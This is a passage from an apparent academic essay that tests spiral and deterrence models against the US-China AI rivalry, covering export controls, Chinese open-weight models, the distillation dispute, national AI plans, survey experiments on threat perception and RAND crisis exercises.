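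Kot cites the political scientist Tai Ming Cheung, who found that Chinese strategists have seen the American defense industry as both a threat and a model since the late 1990s. Elsa Kania, another specialist, found that they studied it closely when designing military-civil fusion. If so, the policy that most alarms Washington is partly modeled on American practice. But Kot did not study Chinese perceptions directly and lists this among the thesis's main weaknesses. As a result, the thesis documents American fear of Chinese companies much better than Chinese fear of American ones, although a security dilemma requires both.

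### Chinese models inside American companies

American suspicion now extends to software that Chinese companies give away. In a report published on November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China warned about Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. They compared the models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace that equipment.

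The examples are civilian. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb uses Alibaba's models to help with about 80,000 daily exchanges with guests and hosts. DoorDash, a food delivery company, has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and thinks replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. Neither company has paid the developers. The committees accept that running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. They are still concerned about dependence and about hidden behavior that ordinary tests might miss.

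The chairmen's evidence about Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, is more relevant to military power. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, only five months after Anthropic announced that model. The developer competes with Zhipu, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology also called the model the most capable of its kind at cyber tasks. Zhipu reached this level despite being on the Entity List. The chairmen say that users can remove the model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

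Anyone can use Zhipu's model, including the Pentagon, so its release is poor evidence that China is hoarding a military advantage. The chairmen instead believe that Beijing subsidizes cheap models to make other countries dependent. They cite a Chinese government directive to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Five days earlier, when it announced the new chip rule, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said the United States was committed to "the global adoption of American technology". Each government treats its own exports as commerce and the other's as a bid for control, much as Acheson assumed that only an aggressor could object to NATO.

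### What one case can prove

Process tracing can show that a cause was present at the right time and that decision-makers referred to it. Kot does this well for the move from checking customers to restricting the whole country, showing that American officials complained that they could not separate civilian from military buyers and then stopped trying to. But one case cannot show that other pairs of rivals would behave the same way, or how much this concern contributed to the tighter restrictions.

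The main rival explanation is that the United States grew more hostile to China and wanted to stay ahead. Hostility could have produced both the controls and the belief that every Chinese company works for the army. In September 2022, three weeks before the October 7 rule, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that the United States should no longer aim to stay only a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies and "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". That goal would be a reason for controls even if every Chinese company could prove it had no military customers.

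Kot proposes testing this objection by finding two periods in which the United States felt equally threatened by China but differed in how well it could tell civilian from military uses, then comparing the controls. Kot doubts that two such periods exist. The thesis also uses the strictness of the controls to measure how threatened Washington felt, so it could not hold the perceived threat constant while comparing the controls.

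The earlier history favors the rival explanation on one point, because hostility seems to decide whether a country faces controls at all. The United States refused to distinguish between Chinese customers in the 1950s, when China was an enemy. By the 1980s China was a partner, and there was no need to distinguish between them. Israel's technology companies also have close ties to its military, yet the United States has never imposed anything like the October 7 rules on Israel. The difficulty of recognizing military use may still decide how broad the controls are.

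If Kot is right, Washington can be expected to relax some controls when Chinese companies credibly separate their civilian work from the military. If the real cause is Washington's wish to stay ahead, proof of peaceful use would change little, because a successful civilian company would still threaten the American lead.

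## Government conduct: does the US-China record look like a spiral?

Kot's thesis explains why one government grew stricter, but a spiral requires two governments to react to each other. Since 2016 the United States and China have published AI plans, set targets and accused each other in public. Most of these acts have dates, which makes it possible to ask whether each was a response to something the other side had done.

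### Three accounts and what they predict

The spiral and deterrence models predict different government responses when a rival gets tougher or holds back. A third account gives the rival almost no role. In it, governments fund AI for growth, companies invest for profit, and politicians talk about the rival because it helps them win arguments at home.

| | Spiral model | Deterrence model | Domestic account |
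|---|---|---|---|
| **What prompts a new program** | The rival's last move | A chance to gain | Growth, profits, elections or a new technology |
| **When the rival gets tougher** | The state speeds up | The state backs down | Little changes |
| **When the rival holds back** | The state slows down | The state pushes ahead | Little changes |

Even an ambitious government would call its own moves defensive, so such statements don't help to choose between the three accounts. The bottom row would be the most useful, but neither government has held back on AI long enough to show how the other would respond.

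### A board game and a national plan

In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's primary AI innovation center by 2030. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and says China must take the initiative because the major developed countries have adopted AI strategies to strengthen their economies and protect their security. That reasoning sounds like one side of a spiral, but the plan also calls AI an engine of growth and expresses hope that it will help with an aging population, pollution and social stability. Its main numerical targets are for the size of the core AI industry, which is meant to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030.

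Elsa Kania traced the plan's origins in *China's AI Agenda Advances* (The Diplomat, 2018). In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol at least a decade earlier than experts had expected. By July the central authorities had approved drafting a new AI plan. AI Business' *Beijing Plans for AI to Be Made in China by 2030* recounts interviews with two professors who had advised the government. They described Lee's defeat as a sort of Sputnik moment. The professors spoke anonymously, but their account is consistent with the dates.

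If they are right, China was responding to a private laboratory's success at the board game Go. The Obama administration published its main AI reports in October 2016, three months after Beijing had approved the drafting of the Chinese plan, so the reports could have influenced the plan's contents but can't have started it.

Chinese companies had been pressing for something similar. In 2015 Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, proposed a "China Brain" program with large state investment, and welcomed military money for it. Kania notes that the 2017 plan resembles this proposal. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, point out that China's technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. An earlier government plan, issued in May 2016 and translated in CSET's *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year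 Action and Implementation Plan*, was meant to "cultivate new momentum for economic development". The domestic account explains why a plan was likely, while AlphaGo helps explain why AI became a priority so quickly. AI was not among China's 15 scientific "megaprojects" in August 2016, but in May 2017 the science ministry announced that it would become the sixteenth.

The American response to the 2017 plan is easier to document. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and the commission's 2021 final report cited China's ambition to overtake the United States as a reason for urgent action.

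### The call for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024 another body that advises Congress, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Jacob Helberg, a member of the commission, told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI. He also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the American military.

No Chinese move clearly prompted this recommendation. China had successful AI companies and a national plan for AI, but no known state program to build AGI. The commission was responding to what China might do, as the British Admiralty did in 1909. Such a response can begin a spiral, but an advisory commission cannot commit the government, and nobody has shown that China began an AGI program because of the recommendation.

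DeepSeek's release of R1 two months later was a definite Chinese advance and alarmed Americans, but some of them drew a different conclusion from the commission's. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports that several analysts thought R1 strengthened the case for holding China back, for example with export controls, rather than for speeding up American work. It also warns that Western observers have tended to overestimate Chinese progress.

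### Two replies that came after three days

On January 23, 2025, three days after DeepSeek released R1, President Trump signed an order to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order was probably not a response to R1. The Republican Party had promised in July 2024 to repeal President Biden's AI order, and alarm about R1 did not reach the stock market until January 27.

Trump's order gave officials 180 days to write an AI action plan, and the White House published it on July 23. *Against racing to AGI* notes that the plan's title includes the words "Winning the Race" and that its text calls it "imperative" for the United States and its allies to win. China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan three days later, at an annual conference in Shanghai. The deadline and the conference largely determined when the two plans came out, so the timing is weak evidence that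 China was responding to the United States. China had also been promoting its own ideas on governing AI since 2023.

The contents of the American and Chinese plans suggest competition for the same customers. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), the American plan supports open-weight models, wider access to compute, and exports of complete AI systems to allies. The Chinese plan calls for cross-border open-source communities, shared technical documents, and help for developing countries. Each government wants other countries to build on its technology, and would probably want this even if neither feared the other.

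Timing is poor evidence of cause partly because both governments announce so much. Suppose each makes a major AI announcement three times a year, at random times and without regard to the other. After any Chinese announcement, the chance that at least one American announcement follows within three months is

1 − *e*^(−0.75) ≈ 53 percent.

A historian who treated every pair of closely timed US and Chinese actions as a move and a reply would find a spiral even if the two governments were ignoring each other. Both may also react to the same event, as they did when ChatGPT appeared. A government can also act first because it expects its rival to act, so its response comes before the action that prompted it. A government's stated reason for acting is better evidence than the timing, though an agency that wants money has a motive to mention the rival. The best evidence would be a comparison with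 what the government would have done without the rival's action.

### How Chinese developers reacted to American decisions

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, attempted such a comparison with software developers. On the code-sharing site GitHub, they counted "forks", which are copies of a software project that developers make in order to change it. Around major American policy decisions, weekly forks of projects related to large language models rose by 0.143 per project among those associated with China, about 12 times the increase of 0.012 among those associated with the United States. The difference was greatest around export controls on computing hardware.

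The American projects serve as a comparison group. A new model that excited programmers everywhere should have raised forks in both countries. But a development that mattered mainly in China, such as a popular new Chinese model, would produce the same pattern, so the result shows an association but does not prove cause. The increase is also modest in absolute terms, at roughly one extra fork per project every seven weeks. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also gave more attention to methods that save compute, as one would expect from people short of chips.

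The controls probably strengthened an existing trend. Jin and colleagues find support for openness in Chinese policy as early as 2015, and technological self-reliance was already a priority in the five-year plan that began in 2016. But ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States needed more open-source models to counter China's. American restrictions, Chinese adaptation and an American response to it make a plausible spiral, though an unusual one, because much of the resulting software is free for the other side to use.

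Even a clear Chinese reaction would not prove that the restrictions were a mistake. Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* cites Charles Glaser's point that competition can be a rational choice even when the rival is sure to respond. Controls might slow China's military programs by more than the extra Chinese effort speeds them up. In that case, the restraint that follows from the spiral model would be the wrong policy, even though China had reacted as the model predicts.

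### The distillation dispute

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) identifies the companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and the targets as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024 and hidden their requests by spreading them across cloud providers and resellers. Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, adds that they allegedly cut costs by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams.

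Beijing replied the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The ministry said the accusation came from American anxiety and a wish to monopolize computing power. It had already claimed in July that many American companies distilled Chinese models. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to self-reliance.

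These replies only partly answer the charge. The American agencies accepted that distillation can be legitimate, but objected to companies using it to copy restricted capabilities through disguised accounts, against the terms of use. But Chen and Li complain that the agencies published no evidence. The agencies also said only that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying the government ordered it.

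Each account can explain the episode. On the deterrence model, Chinese companies exploited American openness, and the remedy is to restrict access. On the spiral model, Washington and the American laboratories cut Chinese companies off from the best chips and models, so the companies found another way to keep up, and Washington then treated this as an attack. On the domestic account, any developer with limited money would copy a better model if it could.

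It would help to know whether Chinese companies distilled more after each American restriction, or whether companies in countries without restrictions distilled just as much. But the public dates are mostly those of the accusations. Anthropic accused Chinese companies in February 2026, and OpenAI did so early that year. The White House followed in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), and the security agencies in September. Anthropic and OpenAI had a commercial interest in making the accusation, but they were also the first who could have noticed the distillation, because the requests came to their own servers.

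This is the only pair of statements in the record in which the second undoubtedly answered the first. It is less clear that policy escalated along with the rhetoric. The American agencies recommended defensive steps, such as better detection and intelligence sharing between companies. The Chinese ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures", but only if Washington acted against Chinese companies on this pretext. Two weeks later, Trump received Xi in Washington as planned.

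### Are China's leaders racing to AGI?

Some Chinese companies want to build AGI. DeepSeek's founder has called it his goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, spoke of going beyond it to superintelligence. China's leaders talk about AI differently. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes Xi at an April 2025 Politburo session, calling AI a strategic technology and telling officials to master high-end chips and basic software. The official summary of that session stressed practical applications.

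Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, who argues that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

Chinese conduct offers some support for this. A government that expected the first state with AGI to win permanently would be unlikely to let its companies publish the weights of their best models, and it would want every advanced chip it could buy. Beijing encouraged open models and discouraged purchases of the H200. But a country that is behind loses less by publishing, because the leader has little to learn from it. A shortage of compute would also keep China from racing even if its leaders wanted to. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, warns that Beijing's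 deliberations are so closed that scholars have to infer its intentions from public messages and successive drafts of rules. The record therefore shows that China is not visibly racing to AGI, but it doesn't show whether its leaders want to get there first.

Chinese leaders and scientists also talk about rivalry. In 2018 Xi told officials to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. In February 2025 the computer scientist Gao Wen wrote in the Communist Party's newspaper that AI was a "strategic commanding height" in the competition among major powers. These statements describe a contest for industrial and technological leadership, which could go on for decades without anyone expecting a final winner.

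### Arms race or sales pitch?

Scharre's case against calling this an arms race rested mainly on the small military budget for AI in 2020. He used Michael Wallace's definition, which has a second condition that matters more now that spending is much larger. The growth must come from military competition and "not from domestic forces exogenous to this rivalry". Calling data center construction an arms race under this definition therefore requires showing that the rivalry is driving it. If American companies are building because they expect to make money, the construction doesn't qualify, however fast it grows.

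Ó hÉigeartaigh and others think companies deliberately present the direction of influence backwards. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes their argument that many of the people who promote the race story stand to gain from it through investment and looser regulation. Abiri collected examples. In March 2025 OpenAI warned the US government of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and argued that state AI laws could undermine national security. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. The argument predates the current boom. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included the point that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

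These examples show that companies have a motive to exaggerate the threat, but they do not show how large it is, because a company can also profit from a true warning. Companies also want different policies. Laboratories that worry about distillation have reason to support restrictions on China, while Nvidia loses sales because of those restrictions. The domestic account would be more convincing if it could be used to predict which companies will prevail.

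Politicians who cite competition with China can have other reasons to oppose regulation. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", in contrast to European-style regulation, but he might well have opposed such regulation even if China had no AI industry. China also relaxed its planned rules on generative AI in 2023, dropping a draft requirement that companies get licenses before release. Abiri cites scholars who attribute the change to a wish to help Chinese companies compete. But the final rules kept security assessments and censorship. They also came 18 months before Trump's order, so the Chinese relaxation was not a response to the American one.

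### Countries without a rival

Many countries without a rival have shown no less interest in AI than those with one, which suggests that fear of a rival is not the main reason for state support. Canada, which faces no comparable rival, announced a national AI strategy in March 2017, four months before China did. The United Arab Emirates appointed a minister for AI that October. In April 2025 the European Commission said it aimed to make the European Union a global leader in AI, which Abiri attributes partly to fears of falling behind the United States and China. These fears are mostly about losing industries and influence, since the United States is an ally of most EU members.

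These cases show that governments will produce AI strategies even without a security dilemma. Rivalry may still have an effect, because the United States and China have done things that Canada has not. Canada has no equivalent of the October 7 rules, and no Canadian commission has proposed a Manhattan Project. A fairer test would compare the military share of AI spending in states with and without rivals, adjusting for the size of their economies, but few governments publish the necessary figures.

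### Chinese views of the rivalry

Xiao calls the rivalry a security dilemma and blames both Washington and Beijing. In Xiao's account, American suspicion grew after Chinese moves, including the "Made in China 2025" industrial program and heavier investment in high technology. Xiao wants both governments to define narrow security "red lines" and stop extending them.

*Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (Beijing Review, 2026) presents a similar argument by Edemilson Paraná, that American restrictions and haste encourage Chinese self-reliance, and that Chinese advances then persuade Washington that it needs more restrictions and more haste. Paraná calls this a technological security dilemma and thinks it can escalate without either side wanting it to. The conclusion that American restrictions are counterproductive may be true, but it also serves the interests of the Chinese state, which owns the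 magazine.

Other Chinese commentators don't think the problem is mutual. Liu Wei, of Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told Chen and Li that Washington treats commercial competition as a security threat in order to justify more sanctions. At the United Nations in 2023, Ambassador Zhang Jun accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony. On this view, the United States is the expansionist state and China should stand firm. The Commerce Ministry applies the deterrence model to Washington when it threatens countermeasures.

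China's reaction to an essay by Dario Amodei in September 2026 shows how a call for restraint can sound to a rival. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed slowing AI development for safety and said this would require cooperation with China. In the same essay, he said the United States should slow China's progress, partly by keeping its chip restrictions. China's Foreign Ministry condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The critics ignored the offer of cooperation, but they were right that Amodei wanted China to stay behind, so the episode is closer to Van Evera's spiral without misunderstanding.

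### The case that China wants more than safety

Those who favor the deterrence model can point to China's record outside AI. In 2015 Xi said in Washington that China did not intend to militarize the Spratly Islands, a disputed group in the South China Sea. China later put missiles on some of them, and it has never renounced the use of force against Taiwan. In its 2017 AI plan, China wrote of seizing a first-mover advantage and linked AI to national defense. According to Chen and Li, the September advisory warned that distilled capabilities could strengthen Chinese military and cyberattack forces for use against the United States and its allies.

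The two countries' plans state similar aims. If China's aim of leading the world in AI is a sign of expansionism, so is America's declared aim of "global AI dominance". In September 2026 Trump wrote that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Bessent said there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won. Chinese officials have to guess whether American officials who believe this are defending their country against a disaster or trying to secure a permanent advantage over everyone else.

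Conduct over Taiwan and the Spratlys is stronger evidence than slogans, because governments had to give something up to act. But China could want Taiwan badly and still regard AI mainly as a source of growth, or it could build AI for its army because it expects the United States to defend the island. Glaser's point that a state can be greedy and insecure at once applies to both governments.

Specialists on China disagree about its wider aims. Rush Doshi's *The Long Game* (2021), which relies heavily on Communist Party documents, argues that Beijing has a long-standing strategy to displace the American-led order, first in Asia and then globally. *What Does China Want?* (2025), by David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan, uses thousands of Chinese articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches to argue that China's aims are limited, have changed little over time and mostly concern its own borders and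 stability.

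## Survey experiments: how people read a rival's intentions

Experiments can show how much a disagreement like the one between Doshi and Kang's team depends on the reader. Researchers randomly assign people to read slightly different accounts of the same event, then compare their answers. Because the assignment is random, any large difference between the groups must come from the wording.

### Our moves and theirs

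In 2016, Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran matching survey experiments in China and the United States, with one conflict scenario set in the South China Sea and another in Hawaii. People in both countries thought their own side had acted defensively and the other side offensively, as the spiral model predicts, and this pattern was stronger among Chinese respondents. Abbe (2026), reviewing research on how the two countries perceive each other, adds that Chinese respondents judged American intentions far more harshly than Americans judged Chinese ones.

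An earlier study that Abbe describes found a similar asymmetry in what Americans thought ordinary Chinese people wanted. Participants preferred to reduce military activity in the South China Sea, but generally assumed that Chinese citizens would rather escalate. Those who thought the Chinese were much like themselves tended to assume the Chinese shared their preferences. The others relied on a stereotype of the Chinese as competitive and eager to dominate.

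These answers show that people apply a double standard, but a suspicious person may still be right. *Sovereignty, Security, & U.S.-China Relations* (Zeller, Sexton and colleagues, 2025) found that most Chinese respondents believed the United States was trying to limit China's development. A well-informed person who remembered Jake Sullivan's 2022 speech could easily have given that answer. Zeller and colleagues doubt that misperception drives the rivalry. Most respondents also thought peaceful and friendly relations with the United States were important for China's economy, so suspicion of American aims did not make them want a confrontation.

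The 2016 data also predate the trade war, the pandemic and the chip controls. Abbe cites Pew surveys in which the share of Americans who called China an enemy peaked at 42 percent in 2024, and suggests that Americans might now answer more as the Chinese did in 2016. But American opinion has since softened a little. In 2026, 27 percent viewed China favorably, up from 14 percent in 2023, while 71 percent still viewed it unfavorably.

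### When seeing the other side makes things worse

If Butterfield was right to blame a failure of imagination, asking people to imagine how the other side sees them should help. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek tested this by asking some respondents to consider the other side's perceptions before choosing a policy. This made Americans more willing to answer a conciliatory step with one of their own, but it made Chinese respondents more inclined to escalate, because they took the American step as a sign of weakness.

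The most likely explanation is that people who imagine a rival's thoughts draw on what they already believe about the rival. Students in China's Zhejiang province played a game in which they could send money to a partner. Those who first took the partner's perspective sent more when the game was cooperative but less when it was competitive, because thinking about an opponent's motives made them less trusting. Abbe reports similar results from Western participants, some of whom also became more willing to lie.

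Difficulty seeing things from another person's position is a less likely explanation. In one experiment, a partner who could see only some of the objects in a grid told participants which ones to move. Among the Americans, 65 percent asked for clarification or moved the wrong object at least once, while only one Chinese participant did, on one trial. However, a similar comparison of British and Taiwanese adults found much the same biases in both groups. The Chinese respondents in the security experiment probably had no trouble adopting an American point of view, but they imagined a hostile American.

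People can also try to understand someone's fear and fail. In *Effort versus accuracy*, Landau-Wells (2024) asked some of 839 American participants why they considered climate change or illegal immigration dangerous, and asked the others to guess those reasons. Only guessers who also thought the issue was dangerous did better than chance, although the others' wrong answers were close enough to show that they had tried. Sharing the belief mattered more than belonging to the same party, and thinking first about the worried people's emotions did not help. If the same is true of rival governments, an American official who sees no danger to China in American AI will probably misjudge what Chinese officials fear, however hard that official tries. Judging a foreign rival should be even harder than the task in the study, which covered domestic issues and involved no one trying to deceive anyone.

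Perspective taking helps in some settings. Casler and Groves's *Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes* surveyed 6,292 people and found that prompting them to consider other countries' views modestly increased support for international cooperation, though only among those weakly attached to a party. In a simulated arms race with Canadian participants, pairs in which both players were good at taking the other's perspective reached peaceful outcomes more often, while pairs high in empathy, meaning that they felt concern for the opponent, reached them less often.

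Studies of this kind can also disagree because researchers combine their data differently. *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), a reanalysis of survey data from China and the United States, finds that perspective taking reduces support for escalation, while nationalism reliably increases it. An average over two countries can hide opposite effects. If perspective taking lowered support for escalation by ten points among Americans and raised it by five among an equal number of Chinese, the combined result would be a fall of 2.5 points, which describes neither country and would mislead anyone hoping to calm the Chinese public.

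Telling people why they have less to fear may not work either. *Faculty members*, a University of Hong Kong directory, summarizes parallel experiments that Quek and Mark Bell ran in China and the United States in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted people to think about four things that theorists expect to ease a security dilemma: distinguishability (whether defensive weapons can be told from offensive ones), bilateral trade, nuclear weapons, and how each side's fear feeds the other's. None of the four easily reduced the sense of threat. This is evidence that better explanations would not be enough. It is weaker evidence against Jervis's theory, because reading about distinguishability is a poor substitute for watching a rival buy only defensive weapons for ten years.

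### What hawks and doves make of a concession

Signaling theorists usually assume that costlier concessions are more convincing. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2020) doubted in *The Price of Peace* that cost alone determines how convincing a concession is, since people tend to accept news that fits their beliefs and dismiss news that doesn't. In two survey experiments on the American public, the people who became more trusting after a costly conciliatory signal were mostly those who had needed the least reassurance. Trust rose more among doves than among hawks, so the signal widened the gap between the two groups.

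Different initial beliefs alone would not produce much of this effect. Suppose a hawk puts the chance that a rival is peaceful at 20 percent and a dove puts it at 60. Both agree that a peaceful state would be twice as likely as a hostile one to make a certain concession. After the concession, the hawk's estimate should rise to 33 percent and the dove's to 75, gains of 13 and 15 points. A hawk whose estimate barely changes must believe that a hostile state would have made the same concession, perhaps to buy time or because pressure was working. A government that wants to reassure a hawk therefore has to learn which acts the hawk thinks a hostile state would refuse.

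Politicians differ among themselves in much the same way. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (2018), Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon tested two kinds of costly signal on 89 current and former members of the Israeli parliament, the Knesset: public threats, which are embarrassing to abandon, and military mobilization, which costs money whether or not a war follows. Both signals made the legislators and members of the public think a country was more likely to stand firm. But the legislators varied a great deal in how much they believed the signals, and their general outlook on foreign policy explained this variation better than their military or political experience did.

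A sample this small can reveal only large effects. If researchers divided 90 people into three equal groups and the answers had a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale, two groups would have to differ by about ten points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The signals also conveyed resolve, whereas a state that wants its rival to believe its new data center is harmless has to communicate nearly the opposite. People who can recognize a serious threat may not be able to tell when an offer is serious.

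Even for resolve, a rival may believe a signal without backing down. In laboratory experiments that Quek published in 2016, players with strong resolve were more likely to burn resources to prove it, as the theory predicts, but their opponents backed down less often than these players expected. Participants in the Knesset experiment said what they thought of a signal, whereas Quek's players had to decide how to respond to one.

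A person's mood and position also affect which model comes to mind. Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Caleb Pomeroy found in a time-pressure experiment and three other studies that quick, intuitive judgment favors retaliation and the deterrence model, while slower thought favors diplomacy. In *The Damocles Delusion*, Pomeroy found that a sense of national power makes people see more threats, partly because it encourages them to rely on gut feeling. The evidence includes experiments in China and the United States, a survey of Russian elites and a large collection of American Cold War documents. If this is right, a country that gains a lead in AI might become more afraid of its rival, which would remove one reason for wanting the lead.

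### Few surveys ask about a rival's AI

Nearly all of this research is about territory, troops and trade. Few published surveys ask people how threatened they feel by another country's AI, and even fewer ask matching Chinese and American samples.

In the closest experiment, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018. Everyone read that an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read a nationalist argument for winning it, some a warning about the risks of racing, and some an appeal to common humanity. On average, Americans weakly agreed both that the United States should invest more in military AI to keep up with China and that it should cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race. The two answers were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), so most people apparently did not see racing and cooperation as alternatives. Only the group that read about the risks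 clearly preferred cooperation. The survey had no Chinese respondents and was conducted four years before ChatGPT was released.

Newer surveys mostly cover AI in respondents' own countries. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. But some of them might have answered differently if they had been told that China would pull ahead. An Ipsos survey in 2024 found that 83 percent of Chinese respondents, compared with 39 percent of Americans, thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks. That suggests Chinese leaders would face less public resistance to rapid development, but it doesn't show how the Chinese public views American AI.

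The 2016 design would be easy to adapt. Researchers could describe the same large data center to people in both countries, vary which government was building it and whether inspectors had access, and ask what the builder wanted. They would need to interpret the Chinese answers with extra care. Abbe points out that the Chinese participants in existing studies tend to be better educated than the general population, and people may be reluctant to criticize their own government's motives in a survey.

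### From one respondent to a government

A survey experiment can show that a piece of information changes individual judgments, which historians can seldom prove from documents. With 1,000 people in each group, however, a shift of about four and a half percentage points is enough to be statistically significant, so a significant effect may leave most people's opinions unchanged. Respondents also read only a few paragraphs and bear no responsibility for what follows, whereas governments have intelligence reports, advisers and time to argue.

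Officials may respond to these experiments much as ordinary citizens do. Kertzer compared 162 experimental treatments that researchers had tried on both political elites and the public, and concluded that political scientists exaggerate the difference between the two. Group discussion does not reliably correct bias either. In three large experiments, Kertzer and three coauthors found that groups were as prone as individuals to biases associated with hawkish choices, such as discounting an offer because it comes from a rival. In another experiment, groups began with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed it less when they received new information. A committee that starts out suspicious of a rival's AI program may therefore be particularly hard to reassure.

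A study of 2,685 foreign policy deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988 found that conflictual decisions became more likely as hawks dominated the discussion, even after allowing for the president's own views. Career incentives could affect what advisers are willing to say. In *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) surveyed nearly 500 American foreign policy and national security professionals and interviewed more than 50. They found a wider range of opinion about China than talk of a Washington consensus suggests, but about a quarter of those surveyed reported professional pressure, and some participants called the result "hawkflation".

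Archives can show how officials used this information. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), Keren Yarhi-Milo compared British judgments of Nazi Germany with American judgments of the Soviet Union during the Carter and Reagan presidencies. Leaders relied heavily on their existing beliefs and on vivid personal impressions, especially from private meetings. Intelligence agencies relied mainly on the rival's military capabilities, which they had the staff and expertise to track. Both sometimes neglected the costly signals that theorists expect them to watch.

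These findings fit some of the experiments. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, saw Soviet involvement in the Horn of Africa as part of a drive to expand, while the secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, saw it as a response to local opportunities. They had access to much the same intelligence but disagreed in the same way as the hawks and doves in the surveys. The archives also show a limit of the Knesset experiment. Its participants had little information beyond the signal they were asked about, whereas a real leader may barely notice a mobilization if he has a memorable conversation that week with the rival leader who ordered it.

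Neville Chamberlain came away from his first meeting with Hitler in 1938 with the mistaken impression that Hitler would keep his word. Reagan's personal impressions of Mikhail Gorbachev were more accurate. After several meetings with him, Reagan said in Moscow in 1988 that he had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in another era. American intelligence analysts, who were still watching Soviet forces modernize, were slower to accept that Soviet aims had changed.

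Intelligence agencies that judge a rival's intentions by its capabilities would probably assess its AI program by counting chips and data centers, which are equally consistent with peaceful and hostile aims. A president who had just had a friendly summit with Xi might dismiss the agencies' alarm, while one who already distrusted China might treat the count as proof of hostile intent.

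## Exercises and simulations: what officials and experts do in an AI crisis

In a crisis exercise, the players advise an imaginary president together, even though they disagree as much as Brzezinski and Vance did. The organizers supply a scenario, then watch which facts the players ask for and which beliefs decide the argument. Governments run these exercises too. Briefly's *Did America just lose the AI race to China?* reports that in 2022 Jake Sullivan used the White House Situation Room for an exercise on how an AI arms race with China might unfold, from trade wars to real wars and possibly AGI. But most published results come from research organizations.

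### A Chinese program and an American claim

RAND ran its Two Moonshots exercise six times. The scenario, described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), began with an intelligence report that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a program to reach AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American AI company told the government that it had crossed a performance threshold it considered AGI, and asked for direct support. The $200 billion is about a fifth of a year's worldwide capital spending on AI, so today the deadline looks more alarming than the sum.

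The format is old; RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* mentions earlier "Day After" exercises on nuclear proliferation. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a report on another scenario in the same series, explains how the AI version works. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours without preparation. A facilitator plays the national security adviser, an expert briefs the group on the crisis, and the players discuss courses of action that their imaginary staffs have prepared. Halfway through, the crisis changes, usually for the worse. Analysts later compare the notes from each run to identify which judgments the players' advice depended on.

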